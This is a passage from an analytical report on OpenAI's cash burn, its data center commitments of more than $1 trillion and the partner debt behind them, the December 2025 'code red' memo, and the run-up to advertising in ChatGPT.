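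The longer forecasts worsened as well. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal put negative free cash flow at $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) calls this an improvement on the roughly $305 billion that OpenAI projected in May, but it is nearly $100 billion more than February's total of about $179 billion. The definitions may differ. If the July figure counts only the years of burn and leaves out a surplus in 2030, it should be compared with $218 billion, which it still exceeds.

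The increase came even though OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to cap OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft at $38 billion through 2030, about $97 billion less than earlier projections, according to Sacra. OpenAI had also raised its 2030 revenue forecast from about $200 billion in the summer of 2025 to $350 billion in the July presentation. Stan adds that partners finance much of the data center construction, so OpenAI's cash burn leaves out part of the cost of its plans.

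### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest competitor, faced similar technical costs but forecast a much smaller cash burn. In the documents Smith describes, OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57 percent of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027, while Anthropic expected its figure to be about a third in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027. OpenAI expected to burn roughly 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before making a profit.

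OpenAI's February forecast raised its expected cash burn to about 83 percent of revenue for 2026 and 92 percent for 2027. On the December figures, cash burn is about 129 percent of revenue for 2026 and drops to 38 percent for 2027 if revenue triples. Anthropic did better than its forecast, at least in the third quarter of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its cash flow that quarter was a positive $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

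Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently when cloud providers resell their models. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its cash burn look smaller as a percentage of revenue, but it doesn't change whether the company burns cash or has a surplus.

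Smith attributes the difference mainly to strategy. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, which provided about 80 percent of its revenue, and avoided image and video generation, which use a lot of compute. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of free users to serve and was working on video, a web browser and a consumer device. Anthropic's example suggests that a company could develop leading AI models without burning cash on OpenAI's scale or selling advertisements.

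OpenAI responded to the December reports by pointing to its growth. According to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), the company told the Financial Times that its annualized run rate had risen by more than 70 percent in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly active users and nearly 100 million paying users. That would mean about 8 percent of users pay, close to the 8.5 percent OpenAI had forecast for 2030, although the paying-user count may include business users, whom the forecast left out.

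New money from investors had raised OpenAI's cash to more than $100 billion by the end of September 2026, four times the lower estimate for the start of the year. Even if it burned $20 billion in the fourth quarter and another $20 billion in the first half of 2027, it would still have about $60 billion in July 2027, when Mallaby's original 18 months end.

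## The data center commitments of more than $1 trillion

OpenAI expects to spend most of its money on compute. By the end of 2025, the company had announced many deals for chips and data centers, and commentators usually put their total at $1.4 trillion.

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to developing 30 gigawatts of compute for $1.4 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. In a post reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, he described the sum as the "total cost of ownership", which normally means the cost of buying equipment and running it over its life. On 6 November he said the commitments covered eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees'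 for massive AI data center buildout* (2025).

Altman's figures work out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. An earlier total of $1 trillion came from multiplying just over 20 gigawatts of deals by about $50 billion per gigawatt, the cost OpenAI executives were using, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. The $1.4 trillion is probably the same kind of estimate, so nobody can split it exactly into contracts.

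### What OpenAI had agreed to

In November 2025, the investor Tomasz Tunguz published a breakdown by supplier that totals $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035. He also assumed a payment schedule, and the fourth column gives the sum of its yearly payments through 2030.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Amount ($ billion) | Payments through 2030 ($ billion) | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
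| Broadcom | 10 GW of custom chips | 350 | 105 | Announced partnership |
| Oracle | 4.5 GW of data center capacity | 300 | 205 | Contract |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | 250 | 100 | Contract |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of chip systems | 100 | 100 | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips | 90 | 90 | Agreement with milestones |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | 38 | 28 | Contract |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | 22 | 22 | Contract |
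| Total | | 1,150 | 650 | |

The firmest commitments are the four contracts for cloud computing and data centers, which total $610 billion. In its October 2025 announcement with Microsoft, OpenAI wrote that it had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services" from Microsoft's cloud business. According to PitchBook's analyst note *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), OpenAI must pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, which would reach the contract's full $300 billion in five years. The figure of 4.5 gigawatts for the Oracle contract is less certain because it comes from AllMind AI, a machine-written news summary.

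The Nvidia entry is the most misleading. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent, which records what two companies plan to agree on. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt went into service. That money would go to OpenAI, and Tunguz's total leaves out the price of the chips. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement", as Fortune (2025) reported.

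The amounts for the other two chipmakers look like outside estimates. They imply $35 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom and $15 billion for AMD. TechRadar quotes Broadcom's chief executive on developing and deploying 10 gigawatts of chips and network systems. AMD's deal works partly in OpenAI's favor because it includes a warrant that could give OpenAI up to 10 percent of AMD if the project reaches certain milestones, according to Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*.

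The capacities in the table add up to 30.5 gigawatts, close to Altman's 30. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* also counts about 30 across the main suppliers. Some capacity may be counted twice, because the chips in Oracle's data centers could be the same ones covered by the Nvidia or AMD deal.

### Why $175 billion a year misleads

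OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in data center commitments averages $175 billion a year over eight years, about 13 times its 2025 revenue. The company was never due to pay that much in 2026.

Suppliers can't charge for most of this capacity until it is built, so the payments start low and rise steeply. Tunguz projects $14 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2027, $112 billion in 2028, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. His figures for the early years understate OpenAI's total computing bill. He assumes $2 billion for Microsoft in 2025, but Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion that year. The $250 billion contract comes on top of earlier purchases, which may explain the difference. For 2027 he assumes $25 billion for Oracle, less than half of PitchBook's figure.

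Investment bankers expected far more to fall due in 2026. IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026), published about a week after the advertising announcement, cites bank projections of more than $80 billion in deferred commitments that year and a $20 billion shortfall in OpenAI's finances. The banks were pitching for OpenAI's business, so they had a reason to stress how much money it needed. OpenAI said their estimates "aren't accurate".

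The $80 billion figure now looks too high. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion, which implies total cash spending of about $80 billion, including salaries and marketing. Some suppliers may also have agreed to wait for payment. The estimated shortfall looks more accurate, because OpenAI would have been $20 billion short if it had started the year with $25 billion, burned $45 billion and raised nothing.

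The steep rise in payments later in the schedule matters more for the advertising decision than the bills due in early 2026. OpenAI would need much more revenue by 2028, and an advertising business takes years to build. The commitments could therefore have been a reason to start selling ads in January 2026, even though the company had enough cash for the year.

### Who borrows and who loses

OpenAI had little debt because its partners borrowed instead. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) breaks down the figures from a Financial Times analysis. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and the investment group Blue Owl Capital and the data center builder Crusoe had taken $28 billion in loans. The remaining $38 billion, for sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle, was still under negotiation in November 2025. Oracle's lenders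 committed the $38 billion in January 2026, according to IFR.

OpenAI's first US data center, in Abilene, Texas, shows how the borrowing works. Blue Owl and Crusoe set up a separate company for the site, and it borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan to pay for construction. Oracle leases the site for 17 years, and its rent repays the loan. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing capacity.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. It would have a claim against OpenAI, but it would still owe rent on a building with no customer. Oracle has a similar problem even if OpenAI pays in full, because its contract with OpenAI lasts about five years, much less than its 17-year lease. If Oracle also failed to pay, JPMorgan would take over the land and the data center. The bank could not pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for the rest of the loan, The Irish Times reports, so they would lose only what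 they had invested.

A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy to the Financial Times as a way to "leverage other people's balance sheets". OpenAI still pays for the computing, but later. Oracle has to recover the rent it pays from what it charges OpenAI, and that rent covers the interest on JPMorgan's loan.

Investors grew more worried about the companies carrying the risk. Edwards quotes prices for credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. Between late September and November 2025, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt rose by about $60,000, to $104,000. For CoreWeave, a smaller company with about $14 billion of debt, it rose by about $280,000, to $640,000. These prices reflect all of investors' concerns about the two companies, and OpenAI was only one of them. CoreWeave, for instance, also had large contracts with Microsoft.

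If lenders became unwilling to finance OpenAI's partners, the partners could not build the data centers on time, however much cash OpenAI itself had. Analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets expected Oracle alone to need to borrow another $100 billion over four years to deliver its OpenAI contracts. New revenue at OpenAI would reassure these lenders too.

### HSBC's $207 billion shortfall

In November 2025, the British bank HSBC included the commitments in a full forecast, which Lichtenberg (2025) describes in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. HSBC's analysts estimated OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030, rising to $1.4 trillion by 2033. They concluded that OpenAI would need another $207 billion in funding by 2030. Lichtenberg at one point calls this "$207 billion of compute", but the figure is a funding shortfall.

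Several of HSBC's assumptions were generous to OpenAI. It expected 44 percent of the world's adults to use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10 percent in 2025, and OpenAI's revenue to exceed $213 billion in 2030. HSBC found a shortfall even though it also assumed that a larger share of users would pay and that AI companies would win part of the digital advertising market.

HSBC's cost estimate assumed that OpenAI would carry out its plans in full. It included the new Microsoft and Amazon contracts and a target of 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than Altman's figure of 30. If OpenAI delayed or dropped some of that capacity, the shortfall would shrink.

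The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. HSBC estimated that doubling the paying share of users from 10 to 20 percent would add $194 billion in revenue, enough to close nearly the whole gap. That would be hard to achieve, since only about 6 percent of weekly users were subscribers in early 2026. HSBC also suggested capturing a larger share of advertising spending, using compute more efficiently and borrowing more, which it thought would be the hardest option.

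HSBC's estimate was much gloomier than OpenAI's forecast at the time. In February 2026, OpenAI revised its forecast to $218 billion of cash burn through 2029, which brought its view of its needs close to HSBC's, although a funding shortfall and cash burn are different measures.

### Whether OpenAI wanted government support

On 5 November 2025, a top OpenAI executive suggested that the government might have a role in financing AI infrastructure. This could include loan guarantees, under which taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders charge less interest on guaranteed loans because they take less risk. Critics interpreted the suggestion as a request to make taxpayers responsible for OpenAI's commitments.

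Altman denied it the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail", according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

He made one exception, for loan guarantees to semiconductor factories in the US. OpenAI had discussed these but "did not formally apply", he wrote, according to Dataconomy. The guarantees would go to the factories, but OpenAI could benefit if they led to more or cheaper chips.

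Senator Warren's office (2026) stated on 29 January that OpenAI had recently made "overt requests" for federal support to "backstop" its commitments. This overstates the evidence, which consists of an executive's suggestion, a prompt denial and talks about chip factories. Still, the executive's remark suggests that people at the top of OpenAI were thinking about how to make its financing cheaper.

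### Friar's defense

Friar defended the spending in her post of 18 January 2026. She wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gave three years of figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized run rate ($ billion) | 2 | 6 | more than 20 |
| Run rate per gigawatt ($ billion) | 10 | 10 | about 10.5 |

The steady ratio of $10 billion per gigawatt is imprecise because it is based on rounded figures. For 2023, the 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and the $2 billion anything from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the true ratio lies somewhere between $6 billion and $17 billion. Independent reporting roughly supports her figures. The Information put OpenAI's capacity at 0.23 gigawatts at the start of 2024 and reported that the company expected about 2.4 gigawatts of Nvidia-powered capacity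 by the end of 2025. Using 2.4 gigawatts would lower the 2025 ratio to about $8 billion.

A steady ratio also can't show that compute caused the revenue. Any two quantities that triple every year keep the same ratio, and three data points give only two growth rates to compare. Rising sales could instead have led OpenAI to rent more servers, or better models could have increased both.

Friar also wrote that more compute would have brought faster growth. OpenAI's shortage of servers in 2025 is some evidence for this. But about 62 percent of what Microsoft charged OpenAI that year was for research and development rather than serving customers. More capacity for training can raise revenue only indirectly, by producing better models.

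Even if the ratio held, OpenAI would not be guaranteed a profit. Thirty gigawatts would bring in about $300 billion a year, but at Altman's $47 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would need nearly five years of revenue from each gigawatt to cover its compute cost, with nothing left for staff or marketing. The plan therefore depends on how long the equipment stays useful and whether revenue per gigawatt rises as chips and models become more efficient.

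Friar also argued that OpenAI could slow down if demand disappointed. She wrote that the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" and that its contracts leave it flexibility across suppliers and types of hardware. The Nvidia letter of intent fits this description, since it was not yet binding and the investment would have followed construction gigawatt by gigawatt.

The cloud contracts fit less well with the idea that OpenAI waits for a demand signal before committing money. PitchBook describes OpenAI's obligations as multiyear commitments that don't shrink when revenue does. It overstated how much was fixed by including the unfinished Nvidia deal, but its point holds for Oracle and Microsoft unless their contracts contain exits that are not public. Smith also reports that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for demand it could not yet foresee.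 Friar concedes part of this in her own post, where she writes that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance".

Her post connects the commitments to advertising more directly than OpenAI's other statements that week. She writes that revenue, which would include advertising, "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". But she is describing the business in general, and she does not say that computing bills forced the move into advertising.

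### Whether $600 billion was a cut

On 20 February 2026, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was targeting about $600 billion in total compute spending through 2030 as it prepared for a stock market listing. Other outlets presented this as a more moderate target than the $1.4 trillion, though Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026) does not call it a reduction.

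Most of the difference between the $1.4 trillion and the $600 billion target comes from the periods they cover. The $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, with payments rising steeply toward the end. Tunguz's schedule puts $650 billion of it before the end of 2030, or $550 billion without Nvidia's investment, and the $600 billion target falls between the two. HSBC's model puts the total by then at $792 billion. OpenAI's target was about a quarter lower than that, so the company may have made a real cut, but a much smaller one than the headline numbers suggest.

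OpenAI's cash forecast from the same month also makes a large cut to its computing plans unlikely. The forecast raised expected cash burn by $111 billion, whereas a large cut should have lowered it unless other costs had risen sharply. OpenAI may instead have chosen a shorter period because investors in a listing would want a target they could compare with its revenue forecasts, which ended in 2030.

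In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected about $856 billion in compute and infrastructure spending through 2030, 43 percent more than its February target. Stan warns that the July category may be broader, which could account for part of the increase. OpenAI expected $840 billion in revenue over roughly the same period, according to 金融界's *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026). It was therefore planning to spend slightly more on compute and infrastructure than it expected to earn from all its products, including advertising.

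These numbers are consistent with the $278 billion of cash burn in the same presentation. Revenue plus cash burn would equal about $1.12 trillion of total spending, which leaves around $260 billion for everything other than compute and infrastructure.

### The commitments at the end of 2026

OpenAI had about $665 billion in purchase commitments on 31 March 2026, mostly for compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which relies on The Information's review of the financial statements. This figure is firmer than any in the announcements. The commitments don't appear as debt on the balance sheet because OpenAI will owe the money only as suppliers deliver. It had no debt on that date and less than $750 million in lease liabilities.

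The match with February's planned spending of $665 billion on training and running models is probably a coincidence, since one figure is a plan through 2030 and the other is a total of agreements already made. Amazon's contract had grown by $100 billion to $138 billion by April 2026, which brings the four cloud and data center contracts to about $710 billion before subtracting what OpenAI had already paid. That is close enough to $665 billion to suggest that the total in the accounts consists mainly of these contracts and includes little of the Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia plans. If so, less than half of the $1.4 trillion Altman announced was a firm obligation several months later.

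The list of suppliers has changed since then. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) adds Cerebras, a chipmaker absent from Tunguz's breakdown, and SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño. Friar argues that having a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices down.

Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the financing for its current round of investment, including the OpenAI build-out, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). That removes one of the main doubts from the previous winter, although Oracle still depends on OpenAI to pay.

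The largest new project is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI is leasing a campus from SB Energy. The whole site is 10 gigawatts, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), and OpenAI's agreement covers up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. This time a chip supplier, Nvidia, is taking on part of the risk by backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes the support as a guarantee for the first 4.25 gigawatts, alongside a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. The first 800 megawatts should start running by 2028.

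## The "code red" memo of December 2025

OpenAI needed far more revenue by 2028 to pay for its data centers. But on 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo that postponed several new sources of revenue, including advertising. OpenAI has not published the memo. The Information reported it first, The Wall Street Journal obtained a copy, and Bloomberg spoke to people familiar with it.

### What Altman ordered

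Altman declared a "code red", the highest of OpenAI's three internal urgency levels, above yellow and orange. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality. Some users had disliked GPT-5, released in August, because it seemed cold and handled simple questions badly.

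Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to each user and to answer a wider range of questions, according to the summary of the Journal's report in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which relies on The Information, adds image generation to the list. The Journal published further details a week later. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and asked for "better use of user signals", meaning feedback from ChatGPT users.

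Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. To free up staff, he pushed back work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He did not cancel these projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

OpenAI had never publicly acknowledged working on advertising. Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025) cites The Information's report that the company was testing several types of ads, including some related to online shopping. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted by PPC Land, therefore took the postponement as confirmation that ads were coming.

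### The earlier warning of "rough vibes"

Altman had warned staff in an earlier memo that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and said he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to a report by The Information quoted in The Decoder.

Accounts conflict on when Altman sent the "rough vibes" memo. The Information published its report on 20 November 2025, according to Xpert.Digital, and The Rundown AI wrote soon afterward that Altman had sent the memo "last month", which means October. Goldman, writing on 2 December, dates it to "last week", but The Information's report was already more than a week old by then. October is therefore more likely. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) attributes the phrase "rough vibes" to the code red memo itself, which seems to be a mix-up.

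The phrase "economic headwinds" is the clearest reference to OpenAI's finances in either memo. The published quotations from the December memo are about ChatGPT's quality.

Altman's advice also changed between the two memos. In the earlier one, he told staff to stay focused through short-term competitive pressure and to make "very ambitious bets", even if OpenAI fell behind for a while. He wanted most of the research team to keep working toward superintelligence. In December, he reassigned people to work on the short-term competition. The most obvious event between the memos was Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November.

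### How far Google had caught up

Gemini 3 set a record on MathArena Apex, a test of very hard problems from recent math contests, and beat other models on several programming tests. It also ranked first on LM Arena, where users see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. *Sam Altman's Code Red*, a thread on the Motley Fool's discussion forum, reproduces the scores. In August 2025, GPT-5 led with 1463 points. In November, Gemini 3 Pro led with 1492, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.1, was fifth with 1461, behind models from Google, xAI and Anthropic.

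The drop from first to fifth reflected a small difference in scores. On the scale such rankings use, a 31-point lead means users would prefer the leader's answer about 54 percent of the time. Most people using both chatbots would probably have noticed little difference on everyday questions. But OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as the best chatbot available, and it could no longer cite the ranking to support that claim.

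Google's Gemini app was also gaining users quickly. Google reported that the app had 450 million monthly users in July and 650 million in October.

| Measure | Period | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | August to November 2025 | Up about 30 percent, to 346 million | Up about 5 percent, to 810 million |
| Website visits (Sensor Tower) | August to November 2025 | Doubled | Up about 1 percent |
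| Website visits (Similarweb) | October to November 2025 | Up 14 percent, to 1.35 billion | Down from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | December 2025 | Up 28 percent | Down 6 percent |
| Share of chatbot app market (Apptopia) | January 2025 to January 2026 | From 14.7 to 25.2 percent | From 69.1 to 45.3 percent |

The Sensor Tower figures come from The Information, and the November visit data come from Kahn and colleagues. The last two rows come from *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Those figures became public after the memo, though OpenAI could track its own traffic daily.

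Sensor Tower estimates that Gemini gained about 80 million monthly users in three months, while ChatGPT gained about 40 million. The absolute numbers are uncertain, since Google's count for October is almost twice Sensor Tower's for November, perhaps because the two define a user differently. But both show Gemini growing much faster than ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's own growth had slowed. Epoch AI puts its weekly users at under 400 million in January 2025 and nearly 800 million in August, or growth of about 10 percent a month. Sensor Tower's figures imply growth of less than 2 percent a month between August and November. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI counted weekly users and Sensor Tower counted monthly users, and Epoch AI warned that it was too early to tell a lasting slowdown from noise. But OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of the year, which suggests that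 the slowdown was real.

Most of that slowdown came before Gemini 3, which had been available for less than two weeks when Altman wrote the memo. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, is a more likely cause of the earlier slowdown because it came out in August and attracted many new users. ChatGPT may also have been running out of people who were easy to win over. ChatGPT's monthly users still grew 180 percent in the year to November, slightly more than Gemini's 170 percent, according to Business Ghana's *ChatGPT's user growth has slowed*.

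Altman soon played down the damage, telling CNBC on 11 December that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", The American Bazaar reports. He had an interest in reassuring investors and customers, but his claim is consistent with the numbers. Although ChatGPT lost traffic and market share, there is no good evidence that it lost users overall.

### Why a company that needed money put off earning it

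OpenAI could afford to postpone advertising because it still had at least $25 billion at the end of 2025. Advertising would also have started with a small test, so a delay of a few weeks cost OpenAI little revenue.

Losing users could have cost far more. Goldman points out that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors. A 5 percent drop in the nearly $10 billion it expected from ChatGPT in 2025 would cost about $500 million a year. If slower growth made investors cut a $100 billion funding round by a tenth, OpenAI would raise $10 billion less. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a company worried about money might still put its product first.

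A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make Gemini entirely free, which could destroy ChatGPT's subscription sales. Google could cover the cost from its profits, but OpenAI was not profitable.

Advertising revenue depends on the number of users, and MacRumors wrote that ads could push people toward other chatbots. That risk was greatest while Gemini was attracting so much attention. Williamson concluded from the pause that OpenAI saw its near-term advantage in usage, product quality and keeping its users.

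This explanation is plausible, but it comes from journalists and analysts, not from Altman. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement of the ad pilot in January, when Gemini was still gaining and its website passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time. If OpenAI had postponed ads mainly for fear of driving users to Gemini, it should have waited until Gemini stopped gaining.

### The case that it was ordinary prioritizing

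Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said on 9 December that many companies occasionally do something similar to a code red. He called it "a way of forcing company focus" and "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had declared code reds before (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*).

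In a podcast interview later that month, Altman said that OpenAI had also declared a code red early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model. He said he expected to declare one "once maybe twice a year for a long time". Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year* that the code reds usually lasted six to eight weeks.

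All three men had a reason to make the alarm sound routine, since customers and investors were reading about a crisis. But the list of postponed projects supports their account. A shortage of engineers and management attention explains every delay, while fear that ads would annoy users can't explain why Altman also postponed Pulse and the health agents, which were meant to make ChatGPT more useful. One employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that staff "were starting to get distracted" by the company's other projects.

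A staff shortage also explains why the delay was so short. OpenAI could return people to advertising once they finished the urgent work, whether or not Gemini was still growing.

Both explanations could be true. OpenAI could have used a familiar management tool because it was unusually worried about Google, and that worry could have been partly financial. But if the postponement was mainly about staff, it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's finances than much of the coverage assumed. The Daily Upside, for example, described the company as "under siege" from its rivals.

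### What came out of the code red

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red had not directly determined its release date, though the extra staff and attention had helped. Her account is believable because Altman had promised in the memo that a new model would come out the following week.

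GPT-5.2 roughly closed the gap with Gemini 3 Pro on standard tests. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent on a set of competition math problems, compared with 96 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two models tied on a combined measure of coding ability. On 16 December, OpenAI released a new image model to compete with Nano Banana.

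No report gives the date the code red ended. OpenAI planned for it to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays, and to finish in late January with a second big product update. Eight weeks from the memo would be 26 January 2026, but the update may have been delayed. On 6 February, Altman told staff in a Slack message that an updated chat model would arrive the following week.

In the same message, Altman wrote that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10 percent a month again (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports*, 2026). The growth seems to have helped restore confidence inside OpenAI, according to Business Today (2026). Similarweb's data also show a recovery in January, but ChatGPT's traffic was still below its October peak.

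The 10 percent figure is hard to match with OpenAI's public numbers. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December, according to The Information, and OpenAI claimed "more than 900 million" on 27 February. A month of 10 percent growth would have added almost 90 million users. Altman may have been describing a brief burst of growth, a recovery from a holiday dip or a measure other than weekly users.

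### Whether work on advertising stopped

OpenAI had been preparing to sell ads for at least two months before the memo. By early October, Simo was interviewing candidates to lead an advertising team, PPC Land reports. Shortly before the memo, the developer Tibor Blaho found references to a "search ad" and a "search ads carousel" in a test version of ChatGPT's Android app, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests ChatGPT Ads, Then Hits Pause as Altman Declares 'Code Red'*. PPC Land also cites a job listing for a paid marketing engineer, but that job involved buying ads to promote OpenAI, so the listing is weak evidence of a plan to sell them.

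During the code red, users complained about app suggestions in ChatGPT that looked like ads. OpenAI switched the suggestions off, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said there were no live ads or ad tests, according to Particle.news. His statement did not address whether employees were designing ads.

OpenAI employees had made mockups of ads by Christmas, including a sidebar with labeled sponsored results, according to a report by The Information that Sun (2025) summarizes. They had also discussed having the model favor sponsored information in its answers. For example, someone asking for makeup advice might see a mascara sponsored by the retailer Sephora, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Said to Explore Advertising in ChatGPT as Monetization Pressures Mount*. The summaries don't date these discussions, so some may have taken place before 1 December.

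The timing is stronger evidence that the work continued. OpenAI announced the ad pilot on 16 January, 46 days after the memo and ten days before the code red was due to end. The first ads appeared on 9 February, two weeks after that planned end. OpenAI could hardly have designed the ads, written rules for them, found advertisers and built the system to show them in two weeks. Either much of the work was finished before the memo, or a team kept going at a slower pace, or both.

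Nobody has reported when OpenAI originally planned to launch ads, so the length of the delay is unknown. Even if OpenAI had been ready to launch them on the day of the memo, which is unlikely, the delay would have been only ten weeks.

### Money and the choice of January

Little in OpenAI's finances is known to have changed between 1 December and 16 January. The company had the same large computing contracts, was still burning cash quickly and still had enough money for about a year or more. Its competitive position had changed, because it had released GPT-5.2 and a new image model, and Altman believed that Gemini 3 had done less harm than he had feared. The state of the product therefore explains the wait better than the company's finances do.

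Financial pressure may still have led OpenAI to start work on advertising a year or two earlier than it otherwise would have. It was recruiting an advertising team by October 2025, a few months after forecasting that it would burn $115 billion in cash through 2029. The memo is weak evidence either way, since Altman delayed the project by only weeks and kept it on the roadmap.

OpenAI announced the ads before its code red was due to end, which is the best sign of haste. The funding talks that winter could explain the hurry, but no published document or statement shows that they set the date. Announcing the ads required far fewer people than launching them, so OpenAI could do it in mid-January without taking many engineers away from ChatGPT.

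## The decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced the ad pilot about 20 months after Altman called advertising a last resort. He had gradually softened his position in public through most of 2025, and OpenAI's internal forecasts already included revenue from free users.

### How Altman's position changed

Altman made the "last resort" remark at Harvard University on 1 May 2024. DT Next's *For whose sake*, a 2025 opinion piece, describes him criticizing ads in Harvard's Memorial Church "last spring", and Harvard Magazine (2024) reports that he spoke there on 1 May. The video description in Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* gives the same date. Some articles, including Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) and Calcalist's *ChatGPT is about to show ads*, wrongly date the remark to October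 2024.

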